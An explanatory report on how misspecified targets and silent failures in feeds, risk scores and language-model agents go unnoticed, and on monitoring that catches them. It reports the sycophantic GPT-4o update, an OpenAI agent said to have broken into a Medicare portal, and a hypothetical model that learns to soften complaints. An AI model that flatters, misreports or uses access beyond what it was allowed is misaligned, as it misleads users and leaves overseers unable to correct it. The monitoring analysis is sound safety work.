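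The companies' own experiments partly support their use of ranking. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter tests in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. At Facebook, an employee wrote in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" that use of the site dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off, and that people liked ranked feeds more. The same employee worried that ranking had made friendship less meaningful, because people could add anyone as a friend without having to see many of their posts. Research on YouTube also suggests that the software isn't to blame for everything. Milli and colleagues point to studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

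The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Twitter audit, which asked the same people about the same posts. Engagement ranking matched users' wishes slightly better than a chronological feed overall, but worse on politics, where most of the concern lies. It is therefore hard to defend the ranking of political tweets as simply what users want. The audit does not show that this ranking harmed users, because someone may read a tweet they would rather not have seen and later be glad to know about it.

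If feeds follow users' stated preferences, users might hear less from people they disagree with, which could be bad for everyone else. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from leaving out tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents.

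The two objections to engagement as a target are that it can misjudge what users want and that it ignores effects on other people. Better surveys would help only with the first. To address the second, a company has to add something to the formula that users did not ask for. Milli and colleagues tried putting less hostile tweets first when users wanted several tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without shutting out the other side, but with only 20 tweets per person it is a rough test. Someone must also define hostility, and the definition is a political choice, a problem Facebook's staff had run into when they argued about anger and protest movements.

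It is also uncertain how much a feed's order changes people's politics. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election had no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. The result from X may differ because Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Neither experiment could measure the effect that the Polish and Spanish parties described, in which a formula changes for everybody and parties start writing different posts.

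### Court cases and regulators in 2026

Regulators and courts have mostly taken up a different complaint, that companies design feeds to keep people watching. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission believed endless new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok, which called the findings "categorically false", could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

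The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). The features it criticised included personalised recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). On 6 November, it criticised TikTok's ranking itself, describing a harmful "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case and let the company respond, so they do not establish a breach.

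A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July 2026, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns one person's injury and the design of whole platforms, so it does not establish whether any particular ranking formula was harmful.

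## Language-model agents that run in the background

Facebook's users could see the posts that its formula chose for them, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also do work that nobody reads as it happens. An organisation can have one sort its mail, summarise complaints or rank job applicants. It can also run one as an *agent*, which carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, uses software to classify scanned documents and send each to the right part of the agency, according to its *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. A language model can also do this sorting.

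### How a wrong answer passes the checks

Suppose a benefits office has a model read each letter and reply with one of five labels. Monitoring software checks that the model replies within two seconds, without an error, and with one of the five labels. Someone writes to appeal against a decision and mentions having moved house. The model labels the letter "change of address". Every check passes, and the appeal deadline may expire before anyone reads the letter, while the sender knows only that the office is slow to answer.

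Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, call such failures *silent*, and those that set off alarms *loud*. They studied gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several companies' models. In one silent failure, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn, called the model and saved the result, so the second to finish erased the first one's addition. The model then answered from an incomplete history. The gateway returned a success code each time, and response times and error rates looked normal. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were also measuring whether chatbots stayed in character through long conversations, and the scores fell when traffic was heavy.

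Their catalogue has five failures, two of them silent, so it shows how silent failures happen but not how common they are. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, about one for every six runs. The tasks came from two security-focused collections, where code can pass its tests and still lack a protection, so the rate may differ for other work.

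### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed record of silent failures in a working agent system. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which search more than 1,100 notes for common themes and send Wu the results through messaging apps. Wu built the assistant with help from Anthropic's Claude, but it runs on other models.

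By June 2026, the assistant had 4,286 *unit tests*, which check that small pieces of code produce the expected results. It also had 827 *governance checks*, which test whether the system still follows its written rules. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while the automatic indicators showed no problem.

One failure began with a malformed character in text the assistant had collected. The character cut off a request to a model, and the request returned an error message. A logging function wrote that message into the same channel as the job's results, so it ended up among the day's findings. The next model, which had instructions to look for themes in those findings, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face (a website where developers share AI models), calling it a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent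 this to Wu as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure *fail-plausible*, because the system turns an error into fluent, false text. The most important fix was a single operator that sent the log messages elsewhere.

Wu's table of how the failures came to light has only one usable number.

| How the failure came to light | Share |
|---|---|
| A person read the output as a user would | About 70% |
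| Code that worked in development failed on the real machine | "High" |
| The system's checks on itself, including a model that reviewed its output | "Rising" |
| Unit tests and pre-launch checks | About 0 |

The clues were ordinary ones, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Wu began spending 30 minutes a week looking at the product without writing any code, and kept finding more this way than the automatic checks did.

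The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, an agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file whose name had a special meaning. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a code word if nothing needed attention. The software removed the code word before sending the reply, so none of the user's messages got a reply. In the 60-day case, the Mac's security settings blocked backups to an external drive. They also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

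For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty line of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this when he deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. Checks added afterwards would have mostly or partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the cause was something nobody had thought to check.

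### A sample of what the tests missed

The near-zero score for unit tests follows from how Wu chose the incidents. A fault that a test caught before it went live never became a silent incident. Suppose that 200 faults arose, the tests stopped 178, and Wu found 15 of the remaining 22 by reading the output. The tests would have caught 89% of all faults and the reader 7.5%, yet in the table the tests would still score zero and the reader about 70%. Wu acknowledges this selection and presents the 70% as proof that a user can notice what a large set of tests has missed.

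The figure may also reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check, and the study omits failures that nobody had noticed by its end. Most of the incidents were malfunctions, so they show how errors can go unnoticed when indicators look good, but give little evidence about how people notice a wrong goal.

The reader had built the system and knew which sources a digest should draw on and when it was due. The person appealing to the benefits office lacks that knowledge and never sees the label. Wu's result therefore supports having someone read a background system's output, but it isn't evidence that people who are affected by the system but don't use it would find 70% of its failures.

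In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), Wu then tried to automate the reading with a program that searches the assistant's output for known warning signs, such as error codes in the middle of an article. The program passes anything suspicious to a language model, which must quote the words it flags. On examples from past incidents, the search caught all six known kinds of fabrication and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. It missed all four new kinds, including an invented conference acceptance. The program then ran live for 12 days without raising an alert. Nobody found a relevant failure by other means in that time, so the trial could not show whether the program worked. Wu had promised beforehand not to report a quiet period as a success.

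The program had at least ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text was cut off.

Of the 24 incidents that Wu had labelled by then, 16 had left no text for such a program to judge. If a user noticed about 70% of the original 22, that is roughly 15 incidents, but at most eight of them could have involved a faulty text. Wu must have noticed the others from different signs, such as a missing message. People notice a missing message only if they expect one, and patients with low Impact Pro scores were not expecting a call.

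Even Wu missed one failure for about five months. Two jobs were sending notes to a storage program in a format it could not read. The program discarded the content of 327 notes, saved a stray setting in place of each, and reported each time that it had recorded the note. Wu discovered the loss in September 2026 while looking into an unrelated question, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

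### A ranking system that drifted towards clicks

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) gives an example closer to goal misspecification. Mukund Pandey, an independent researcher and not the co-author of *Failure Atlas*, describes a ranking system meant to show people "relevant, useful content". Its target was engagement, so it learned to favour items that drew clicks and quick reactions. People's reactions to those items became data for the next round of training, which strengthened the pattern.

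Clicks rose, the usual measure of prediction accuracy held steady, and the servers ran normally, but the content became more sensational and repetitive, and fewer people returned. The operators noticed only after several weeks, from a dip in returning users and from internal reviews. They then found that the most-clicked items were not the ones with the most long-term value. Pandey attributes such delays partly to the division of work, because the team that monitors a model's accuracy is often not the one that monitors whether users return, and data on returning users is reported less often.

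The story is plausible, since Facebook's documents record a similar problem with using engagement as a target. But Pandey does not name the company, date the events or publish any of its data, and the description does not mention a language model. Outsiders can check only the paper's simulations, whose code is public, and none of them is about this case. Pandey also describes the simulations inconsistently, saying in one passage that they used synthetic data and in another that they used public benchmarks.

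Pandey considers one simulation indirect support. It simulates a recommendation system that produces 100 outputs a week and shows an increasingly narrow range of content over five weeks.

| Week | Categories of content | Accuracy | Diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 |
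| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 |

Diversity here is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so in the first week it is 20/100 = 0.2. It then falls sharply, while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88 because Pandey fixed it in that range. The simulation illustrates how accuracy could hide a narrowing range of content, but it cannot show that this happens in practice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a later paper on failures of measurement, nevertheless cites these figures as "empirical data".

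Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread across categories, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Pandey recommends it as an early warning, but it was higher in week 4 than in week 1 even though 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared. The measure seems to have been misspecified, as a target can be, because its formula counted only the categories still in use. An even spread over the remaining eight, measured against the original 20, would give log 8 / log 20, or about 0.69, which would have revealed the loss.

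### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had a similar fault, but this time the public could see the result. The update made the model *sycophantic*. It praised people's ideas uncritically, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

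Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted thumbs rating from users is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the predicted thumbs rating makes up 40% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

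Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Their trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model, so it was a poor check on a model that had just learned to earn thumbs-ups. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

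Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically name sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model flattered users and even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

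OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the rollout began, compared with months or years for most of the other wrong targets. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could read its answers and remember how it had replied the week before. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore.

Users' reactions were less helpful when they enjoyed the flattery. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that by March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails about conversations in which people felt understood as never before. The emails sounded like praise, but the chatbot was confirming some people's delusions.

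The same training could do harm without anyone noticing. Suppose a model summarises staff complaints for a manager, who rates each summary. If the manager prefers gentle summaries, training on those ratings will teach the model to soften the complaints. The manager will be satisfied, and the staff who complained will never see how the model changed their words.

When an agent acts on someone else's computer, its developer can know about the harm well before the owner does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

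## Who noticed, from what signal, and how late

OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within about five days. The UK liver score has been in use for more than eight years and, as far as the public record shows, still has the five-year limit that a patient group criticised in 2015. Other operators took from weeks to years to act, and their delays came at different stages.

### The cases side by side

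A question mark follows a date that is uncertain or approximate.

| System, and when its use or the harm began | Target | Intended goal | First warning | Demonstration | Correction | Signal that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro, by 2013? | Next year's cost | Find the patients most in need of extra care | None known before the demonstration | October 2019, outside researchers | None on record | Illness compared at equal scores |
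| UK liver score, age limit, March 2018 | Survival gained within five years | More years of life from each liver | 2015, a patient group | May 2024, Edinburgh researchers | None on record | Scores calculated for patients of different ages |
| UK liver score, cancer fault, March 2018 | The same | The same | By November 2019?, monitoring committee | By May 2021?, working unit | October 2022 | Few offers to cancer patients |
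| Rotterdam fraud score, 2017 | Recorded breaches of the rules | Correct payments | April 2021, city audit office | 2021?, the city's own tests | Mid-2021? | Bias that remained after four changes of inputs |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, spring 2023 | Applications labelled "investigation worthy" | Fewer and better-aimed investigations | March 2022, Participation Council | May 2022, the city | November 2023 | Wrong flags counted group by group |
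| Facebook's interaction points, January 2018 | Weighted count of interactions | Interaction that does people good | Autumn 2018?, BuzzFeed's chief executive | November 2018, a Facebook researcher | In part, from spring 2020 | Clicks on links with negative comments |
| Facebook's "angry" weight, 2017 | Five points per reaction | The same | 2017?, a staff member | 2019?, data scientists | September 2020 | "Angry" clicks concentrated on false and toxic posts |
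| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | A reward that included users' ratings | Helpful answers without flattery | Before launch?, expert testers | 27 April 2025, OpenAI | 29 April 2025? | Users' reports of flattery |
| Navigation apps on side streets, start unknown | Each driver's travel time | Disputed | By 2017?, residents | None published | None by the companies | None yet |
| Louisville's bus routes, August 2023 | Number of buses | Students at school on time | July 2023?, depot coordinators | 9 August 2023, parents and schools | In part by early 2024 | Late buses |
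| Equifax's scores, March 2022 | Not at fault | Not at fault | By April 2022?, someone at Equifax | By April 2022? | 6 or 8 April 2022 | Not public |
| Facebook's demotion fault, October 2021 | Not at fault | Not at fault | October 2021, engineers | October 2021, engineers | 11 March 2022 | Rising views for accounts that should have lost them |

Some of these dates are disputed. The CFPB (2025) found that Equifax's error lasted until 8 April 2022, but Equifax dates its fix to 6 April. Auditors found that AlphaRoute delivered Louisville's final routes on 17 July 2023, which AlphaRoute disputes, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). The date of the coordinators' alarm depends on that delivery date.

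The Louisville date also depends on what counts as a warning. WDRB reported that parents were phoning officials about unsafe or missing bus stops in the days before school opened. Well before that, the press had covered trouble with AlphaRoute's software in Columbus and Cincinnati, but district staff never checked the company's references, according to auditors' findings reported by Louisville Public Media. Prismatic's timeline goes back further, to a November 2020 state audit that urged the district to include its transport department in discussions of school choice. The school board's presentation on that audit a month later gave no details of the recommendation. The coordinators were the first on record to object to the actual routes, but counting a more general warning could move the date back by almost three years.

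The intervals below follow from the dates. Navigation apps are missing because nobody has published a demonstration.

| Case | Start to first warning | Warning to demonstration | Demonstration to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro | About 6 years or more | None | Over 7 years so far |
| Liver score, age limit | Warning came about 3 years before use | About 9 years | Over 2½ years so far |
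| Liver score, cancer fault | Up to 20 months | About 18 months | About 17 months |
| Rotterdam | About 4 years | A few months at most | A few months at most |
| Amsterdam | Warning came about a year before use | 2 months | 18 months, with a revised model in between |
| Facebook's interaction points | 8 to 10 months | Up to 2 months | About 17 months, in part |
| Facebook's "angry" weight | Probably months | About 2 years | 9 to 20 months |
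| GPT-4o update | Warning came before launch | Unknown, at least 3 days | About 2 days |
| Louisville | Warning came about 3 weeks before use | About 3 weeks | Unfinished in early 2024 |
| Equifax | Up to 3 weeks | Probably none | Days at most |
| Facebook's demotion fault | Days or weeks | None | About 5 months |

### Who warns, and who proves it

In Amsterdam, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates objected first, and the city then had experts re-examine the flagged applications. This is close to the pattern one might expect, in which the people affected warn first and people with linked data (records that join each person's score to what later happened to them) supply the proof. The case of the liver score's age limit partly fits this pattern, since patients gave the warning.

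No patient seems to be on record as warning about Impact Pro, and in Rotterdam the audit office was the first to raise concerns. The patients and welfare recipients could see neither the score nor how it was designed. By contrast, the British patient group and Amsterdam's Participation Council learned about the proposed designs before launch, so they could object without having felt any harm. Residents on shortcut streets could notice the problem without knowing the design because they could hear the cars.

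Staff also noticed problems. A Facebook employee questioned the weight of the "angry" reaction early on, and Louisville's coordinators recognized the problems there just by reading the routes. None of them had suffered from the systems, but they knew the work well enough to guess what the systems would do.

Linked data mattered most for proving harm when the harm was a difference between groups. Nobody needed them in Louisville, where a clock was enough to show the problem, or for GPT-4o, whose answers people could read. The Edinburgh researchers also did without them, but the scores they calculated showed only how the formula treated younger people, not how many years of life those people had lost because of it.

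### Are malfunctions found sooner than wrong targets?

Equifax's error lasted about three weeks, and Facebook's engineers noticed the surge of misinformation in the month it began. But Impact Pro's target went unchallenged for about six years.

But OpenAI recognised the effect of GPT-4o's misspecified reward within three days, because a huge number of people were reading its answers. Malfunctions can also take a long time to notice. In 2022 Equifax found duplicate debts in its files dating back to January 2020, and Wu's assistant discarded the contents of notes for about five months. *Evaluation Blindness* includes a far worse example, the Horizon accounting software that the UK Post Office used from 1999. Its false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Auditors treated the software's figures as correct, so their audits could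 not expose the error.

Noticing a fault probably depends less on its type than on whether someone has something independent to check the output against. Facebook's engineers had the rule that certain accounts should lose views, while Horizon's auditors did not use any independent check. The type of fault matters more clearly for repair. Malfunctions are easier to fix because the operator usually has a correct version to aim for and nobody argues for keeping the bug.

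### Before or after the first warning?

Most of the wrong targets stayed in use longer after the first warning than before it. The committee monitoring the liver score raised the cancer fault within 20 months, and correcting it took another 35. BuzzFeed warned Facebook about its interaction points within ten months of their introduction, and Facebook took about another year and a half to make even a partial change.

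Rotterdam is the clear exception, with about four years of silence before the audit and a suspension within months of it. Impact Pro is hard to classify because more than seven years have passed since the demonstration, but the silence before it was even longer if hospitals used the score long before 2013.

Not every delay after a warning is neglect. Designers of a scoring system hear many objections, and people tend to forget the ones that turned out to be wrong. A warning can also concern a different fault from the one later proved. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the intrusion and the use of age, whereas the city's tests found that the rate of wrong flags differed by nationality and sex. Similarly, OpenAI's testers complained mainly about tone.

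### Known errors that nobody corrects

An error can last for years even after it has been proven and admitted. In *Uncorrected* (2026), the American law professors Freilich and Price describe how the register of deeds in Wake County, North Carolina, listed the wrong owner for a man's house. The office acknowledged the mistake and sympathised, but state law did not allow it to correct the record. In another example, Congress accepted that federal flood maps were full of errors and required the emergency agency FEMA to update and correct them every five years. FEMA has done less than half of this work on schedule, and people still buy houses in flood-prone areas.

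Sometimes an office that holds false information does not even attach a warning to it. The US patent office granted a patent to the blood-testing company Theranos in December 2018, three months after the company dissolved amid fraud cases. Freilich (2023) noted in *A legal scholar explains the need for government databases to retract information* that the patent still stood five years later, with no warning that its information was faulty.

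Freilich and Price attribute such failures to weak public and private means of correction, poor communication between institutions, and too much reliance on self-interest. Each has a parallel among background systems:

- The Wake County office lacked authority, as did the liver doctors who could not override Sarah Meredith's score.
- FEMA had a duty but fell behind, and the approved repair to the liver score's cancer prediction waited 17 months, partly for IT staff.
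- Optum confirmed the bias in Impact Pro on its own national data, but it is unclear what, if anything, this changed for the hospitals using the score.

Self-interest is an especially poor safeguard here. A homeowner has good reason to get an error in a deed corrected, but a patient who has never heard of a risk score won't ask anyone to correct one.

The comparison probably makes background systems look better than they are. Everyone in the Wake County case agreed on who owned the house, whereas extending the liver score's time limit would deny livers to some patients who would otherwise have received them. Facebook had the authority and staff to change its formula but hesitated because the change might lower the number it was trying to raise. However, Freilich and Price chose their examples because the errors persisted, so the examples do not show how often institutions leave known errors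 uncorrected.

A system's earlier results also stay in circulation after it is repaired. Equifax fixed its code in April 2022, but lenders already had the wrong scores. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that on 1 June the mortgage company Freddie Mac told its clients that about 12% of the Equifax scores from the affected weeks might be incorrect. By then, a lender who received a score on the first day of the error would have had it for 11 weeks. Equifax did not post a statement online until 2 August, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story (Fortune, 2022).

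### The failures missing from the list

All of these intervals come from failures that somebody noticed, so they understate how long noticing takes. Suppose that ten systems with wrong targets go into use on the same day. Ten years later, people have noticed six of the failures, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 years, for an average delay of 3 years.

The other four failures have each gone unnoticed for ten years so far. The average delay for all ten systems is therefore at least (18 + 40)/10 = 5.8 years, since those four delays are still growing. The median rises from 2.5 years for the six failures that were noticed to 5.5 years for all ten, however long the last four take to be noticed.

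In general, write D for the time a failure takes to surface and T for the time since the system started. A list of known failures gives an estimate of

E[D | D ≤ T],

the average delay among failures that have had time to surface. This can never be larger than E[D], the average for all of them.

Medical researchers face a milder version of the problem when some patients outlive a study. They know how many did, and standard methods can account for them. Nobody has a list of the four unnoticed failures, so an analyst would see six cases without knowing there had been ten.

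The same effect makes recent failures seem to surface faster than older ones. An analyst who checked the ten systems after only three years would have found four failures, with an average delay of 1.75 years. If a system launched in 2025, any failure noticed by December 2026 must have surfaced in under two years. OpenAI's three-day delay is therefore not evidence that people are getting better at noticing.

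Two biases work in the opposite direction, making delays look longer than they were. First, operators probably fix many faults within hours and never mention them, so the public record may include too few quick discoveries, especially of malfunctions. Second, the record misses early warnings that nobody wrote down. Prismatic found that few of Louisville's district staff had kept notes of meetings or of the reasons for decisions, and that an unusually high number of the people it interviewed worried about confidentiality or retaliation. For wrong targets, these biases seem unlikely to outweigh the missing cases, because an operator whose own metrics look good has little reason to fix the system quickly and quietly.

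### What incident databases add

There are larger collections than these dozen cases. The AI Incident Database, modelled on aviation's accident records, gathers reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from the press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 reports about them.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the organisation responsible. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five met the database's own definition, which requires a direct public acknowledgement. Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and some quoted a company's answer to a journalist. None of the five qualifying reports included an explanation of what the organisation had learned,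 so the database provides very little evidence about how operators discover their own failures. The 48 incidents cannot be used to estimate how often organisations respond, because tagging started late and depends on what volunteers submit.

The database is also skewed towards events that surprise journalists, and nearly all its reports are in English. Richards and colleagues warn that it probably leaves out harms that nobody has yet investigated or put into words. Impact Pro's bias would have been one of these harms before 2019.

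A second study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), classified 499 incidents from two databases and found that most had harmed people who did not interact with the AI system. The main reason was deliberate misuse. In 198 of the incidents someone had used AI to harm others, often with a deepfake, and another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use. This limits what the study can show about background systems, because the victim of a deepfake may well come across the video, but a patient given a low risk score has nothing similar to find.

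The finding also does not extend to AI in general. Li and colleagues cite Velázquez and colleagues' analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Both results describe only incidents that reached the databases. One of the two databases Li and colleagues used defines an incident as a "sudden" event, and they point out that harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear.

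For *Evaluation Blindness*, Priyanka Bajaj collected 36 real incidents from court records, regulators' documents, company reports and the press, and labelled 19 (53%) "silent", meaning that no alarm went off and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the sample is small and Bajaj both chose the incidents and applied the labels. A second person classified 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time on the type of failure, but this check did not cover whether the failure was silent. One type, failure of the measuring system itself, is silent by definition and accounts for five of the 19. Without it, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%.

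A bigger database would not by itself yield better intervals, because the starting dates are often missing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It is unclear when the faulty algorithm became part of the decisions, and also when the harm ended, since the authorities took many children into foster care. The editors also had to decide whether to create one entry for the whole scandal or one for each family. Other facts may be impossible to recover, for instance when an operator did not keep adequate logs.

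Paeth and colleagues find that harms to society are among the hardest to record, because an effect spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one of them. The database has a separate category for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", where an editor could file a warning like the one the patient group gave in 2015. But one of its two main classification schemes explains incidents by their technical causes, and the editors acknowledge that it fits poorly when a system causes harm without a technical failure.

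## Monitoring that would have shown the problem sooner

Incident databases collect failures after someone has noticed them. To find a wrong target sooner, an operator has to measure something other than the target, both for the people the system selects and for those it passes over. Some ways of doing this need only a copy of the model, while others need years of records.

### Measuring the goal as well as the target

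The easiest precaution is for the people responsible to write down briefly, before launch, what the system predicts or optimises (the target) and what it is for (the goal). They then choose a measure of the goal that isn't calculated from the target, and start recording both before the system goes into use. If the target improves for several months but the measure of the goal does not, the system may be misaligned.

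For the UK liver score, the statements would have been roughly "survival gained within five years" and "more years of life from each liver". Seeing them side by side would have made the patient group's 2015 objection hard to overlook. NHS Blood and Transplant could also have published a yearly estimate of life-years gained, which its monitoring summaries left out.

Writing the statements takes almost no work, but measuring the goal can be slow and expensive. A 30-year-old's full gain from a transplant takes decades to observe, so statisticians would have to forecast most of it. The comparison also misses harm to a small group when the average improves, and it cannot show whether the stated goal is the right one.

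### Comparing people with equal scores

An outcome audit looks for differences between groups. It has four steps.

1. Save everyone's score on the day the system produces it, including the scores of people it does not select.
2. Wait, then collect a measure of what happened to each person that does not depend on the target.
3. Sort people into narrow bands by score.
4. Within each band, compare the groups' average outcomes.

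A hospital that did this with Impact Pro would have found that Black patients were sicker than White patients in the same score band. The selected patients are harder to assess, because if a nurse's calls keep someone well, the score will look too high in hindsight. An auditor can avoid this problem by concentrating on people just below the cut-off, who had no nurse.

Many audits instead compare error rates, such as the share of sick people in each group whom the system missed. Coots and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a model of lung cancer risk and a rule to scan anyone whose risk is above 2%. Among people who have the disease, the rule misses 44% of Hispanic, 28% of Asian, 13% of White and 10% of Black patients. Hispanic people's estimated risks are lower overall, so more of those with cancer fall below the cut-off. To miss about 15% of cases in every group, doctors would have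 to scan Hispanic people at a risk of 1.1% but Black people only at 2.3%. Some Hispanic people would then go through scans and biopsies with little to gain, and some Black people who would benefit would go without. This argument assumes that the risk estimates are right for every group, which auditors can test by comparing groups at equal scores.

The main difficulties in running an outcome audit are linking the records and waiting for the outcomes. The audit misses any group that nobody recorded, and it fails where outcomes exist only for the people the system flagged.

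### Changing one fact and scoring again

An operator can also test a score before it affects anyone by changing one fact in every record and scoring them all again, as reporters did with Rotterdam's model. It helps to write down beforehand which way each change should move the score. A liver doctor would have written that adding a tumour must not lengthen a patient's predicted survival without a transplant. Running simulated patients through both of the scheme's models would then have exposed the cancer fault before March 2018.

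Changing a fact in a record and scoring it again takes little beyond computing time and access to the model, and it requires no outcome data. But this test shows only whether the fact changes the score, not whether it should. It can also falsely reassure the tester. Impact Pro did not use race, so changing a patient's race would have left the score the same. To find the problem, a tester would have had to keep the diagnoses fixed and lower the previous year's spending, which few people would try unless they already suspected that the model's target was wrong. Some altered records also describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work history, and their scores mean little.

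### Checking cases the system passed over

If outcomes are recorded only for flagged people (the problem of selective labels), the operator can also investigate a small random sample of unflagged people, ideally using staff who don't know which cases were chosen at random. Rotterdam could have compared the results of its random investigations with the model's scores for each group to learn which groups the model scored too high.

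Random checks also suit language models that sort documents. The benefits office whose model filed an appeal under "change of address" could have a clerk read 300 random letters a month. If the model mislabels one letter in 200, the clerk will find one or two errors in an average month, but has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of finding none. A month in which the clerk finds no errors therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

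Checking letters at random takes a clerk's time. Checking welfare recipients at random also intrudes on many people who appear to have followed the rules. In Rotterdam, investigators found no violation by about 79 of every 100 people chosen at random. For such a check, a request for bank statements would be easier to justify than a home visit.

### Keeping some people on the old system

A holdout shows what would have happened without the system. Before launch, the operator picks perhaps 1% of users at random, leaves them on the old version for a year or more, and compares them with everyone else on the measure of the goal. People may take months to tire of a feed, and a two-week test would miss that. With a holdout, the liver scheme could have measured how many lives the score itself saved.

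The result of a holdout still depends on the measure used. Facebook had a ranking holdout in 2018, but if the company had compared the formulas by interaction points alone, the new one would probably have scored better than the old one.

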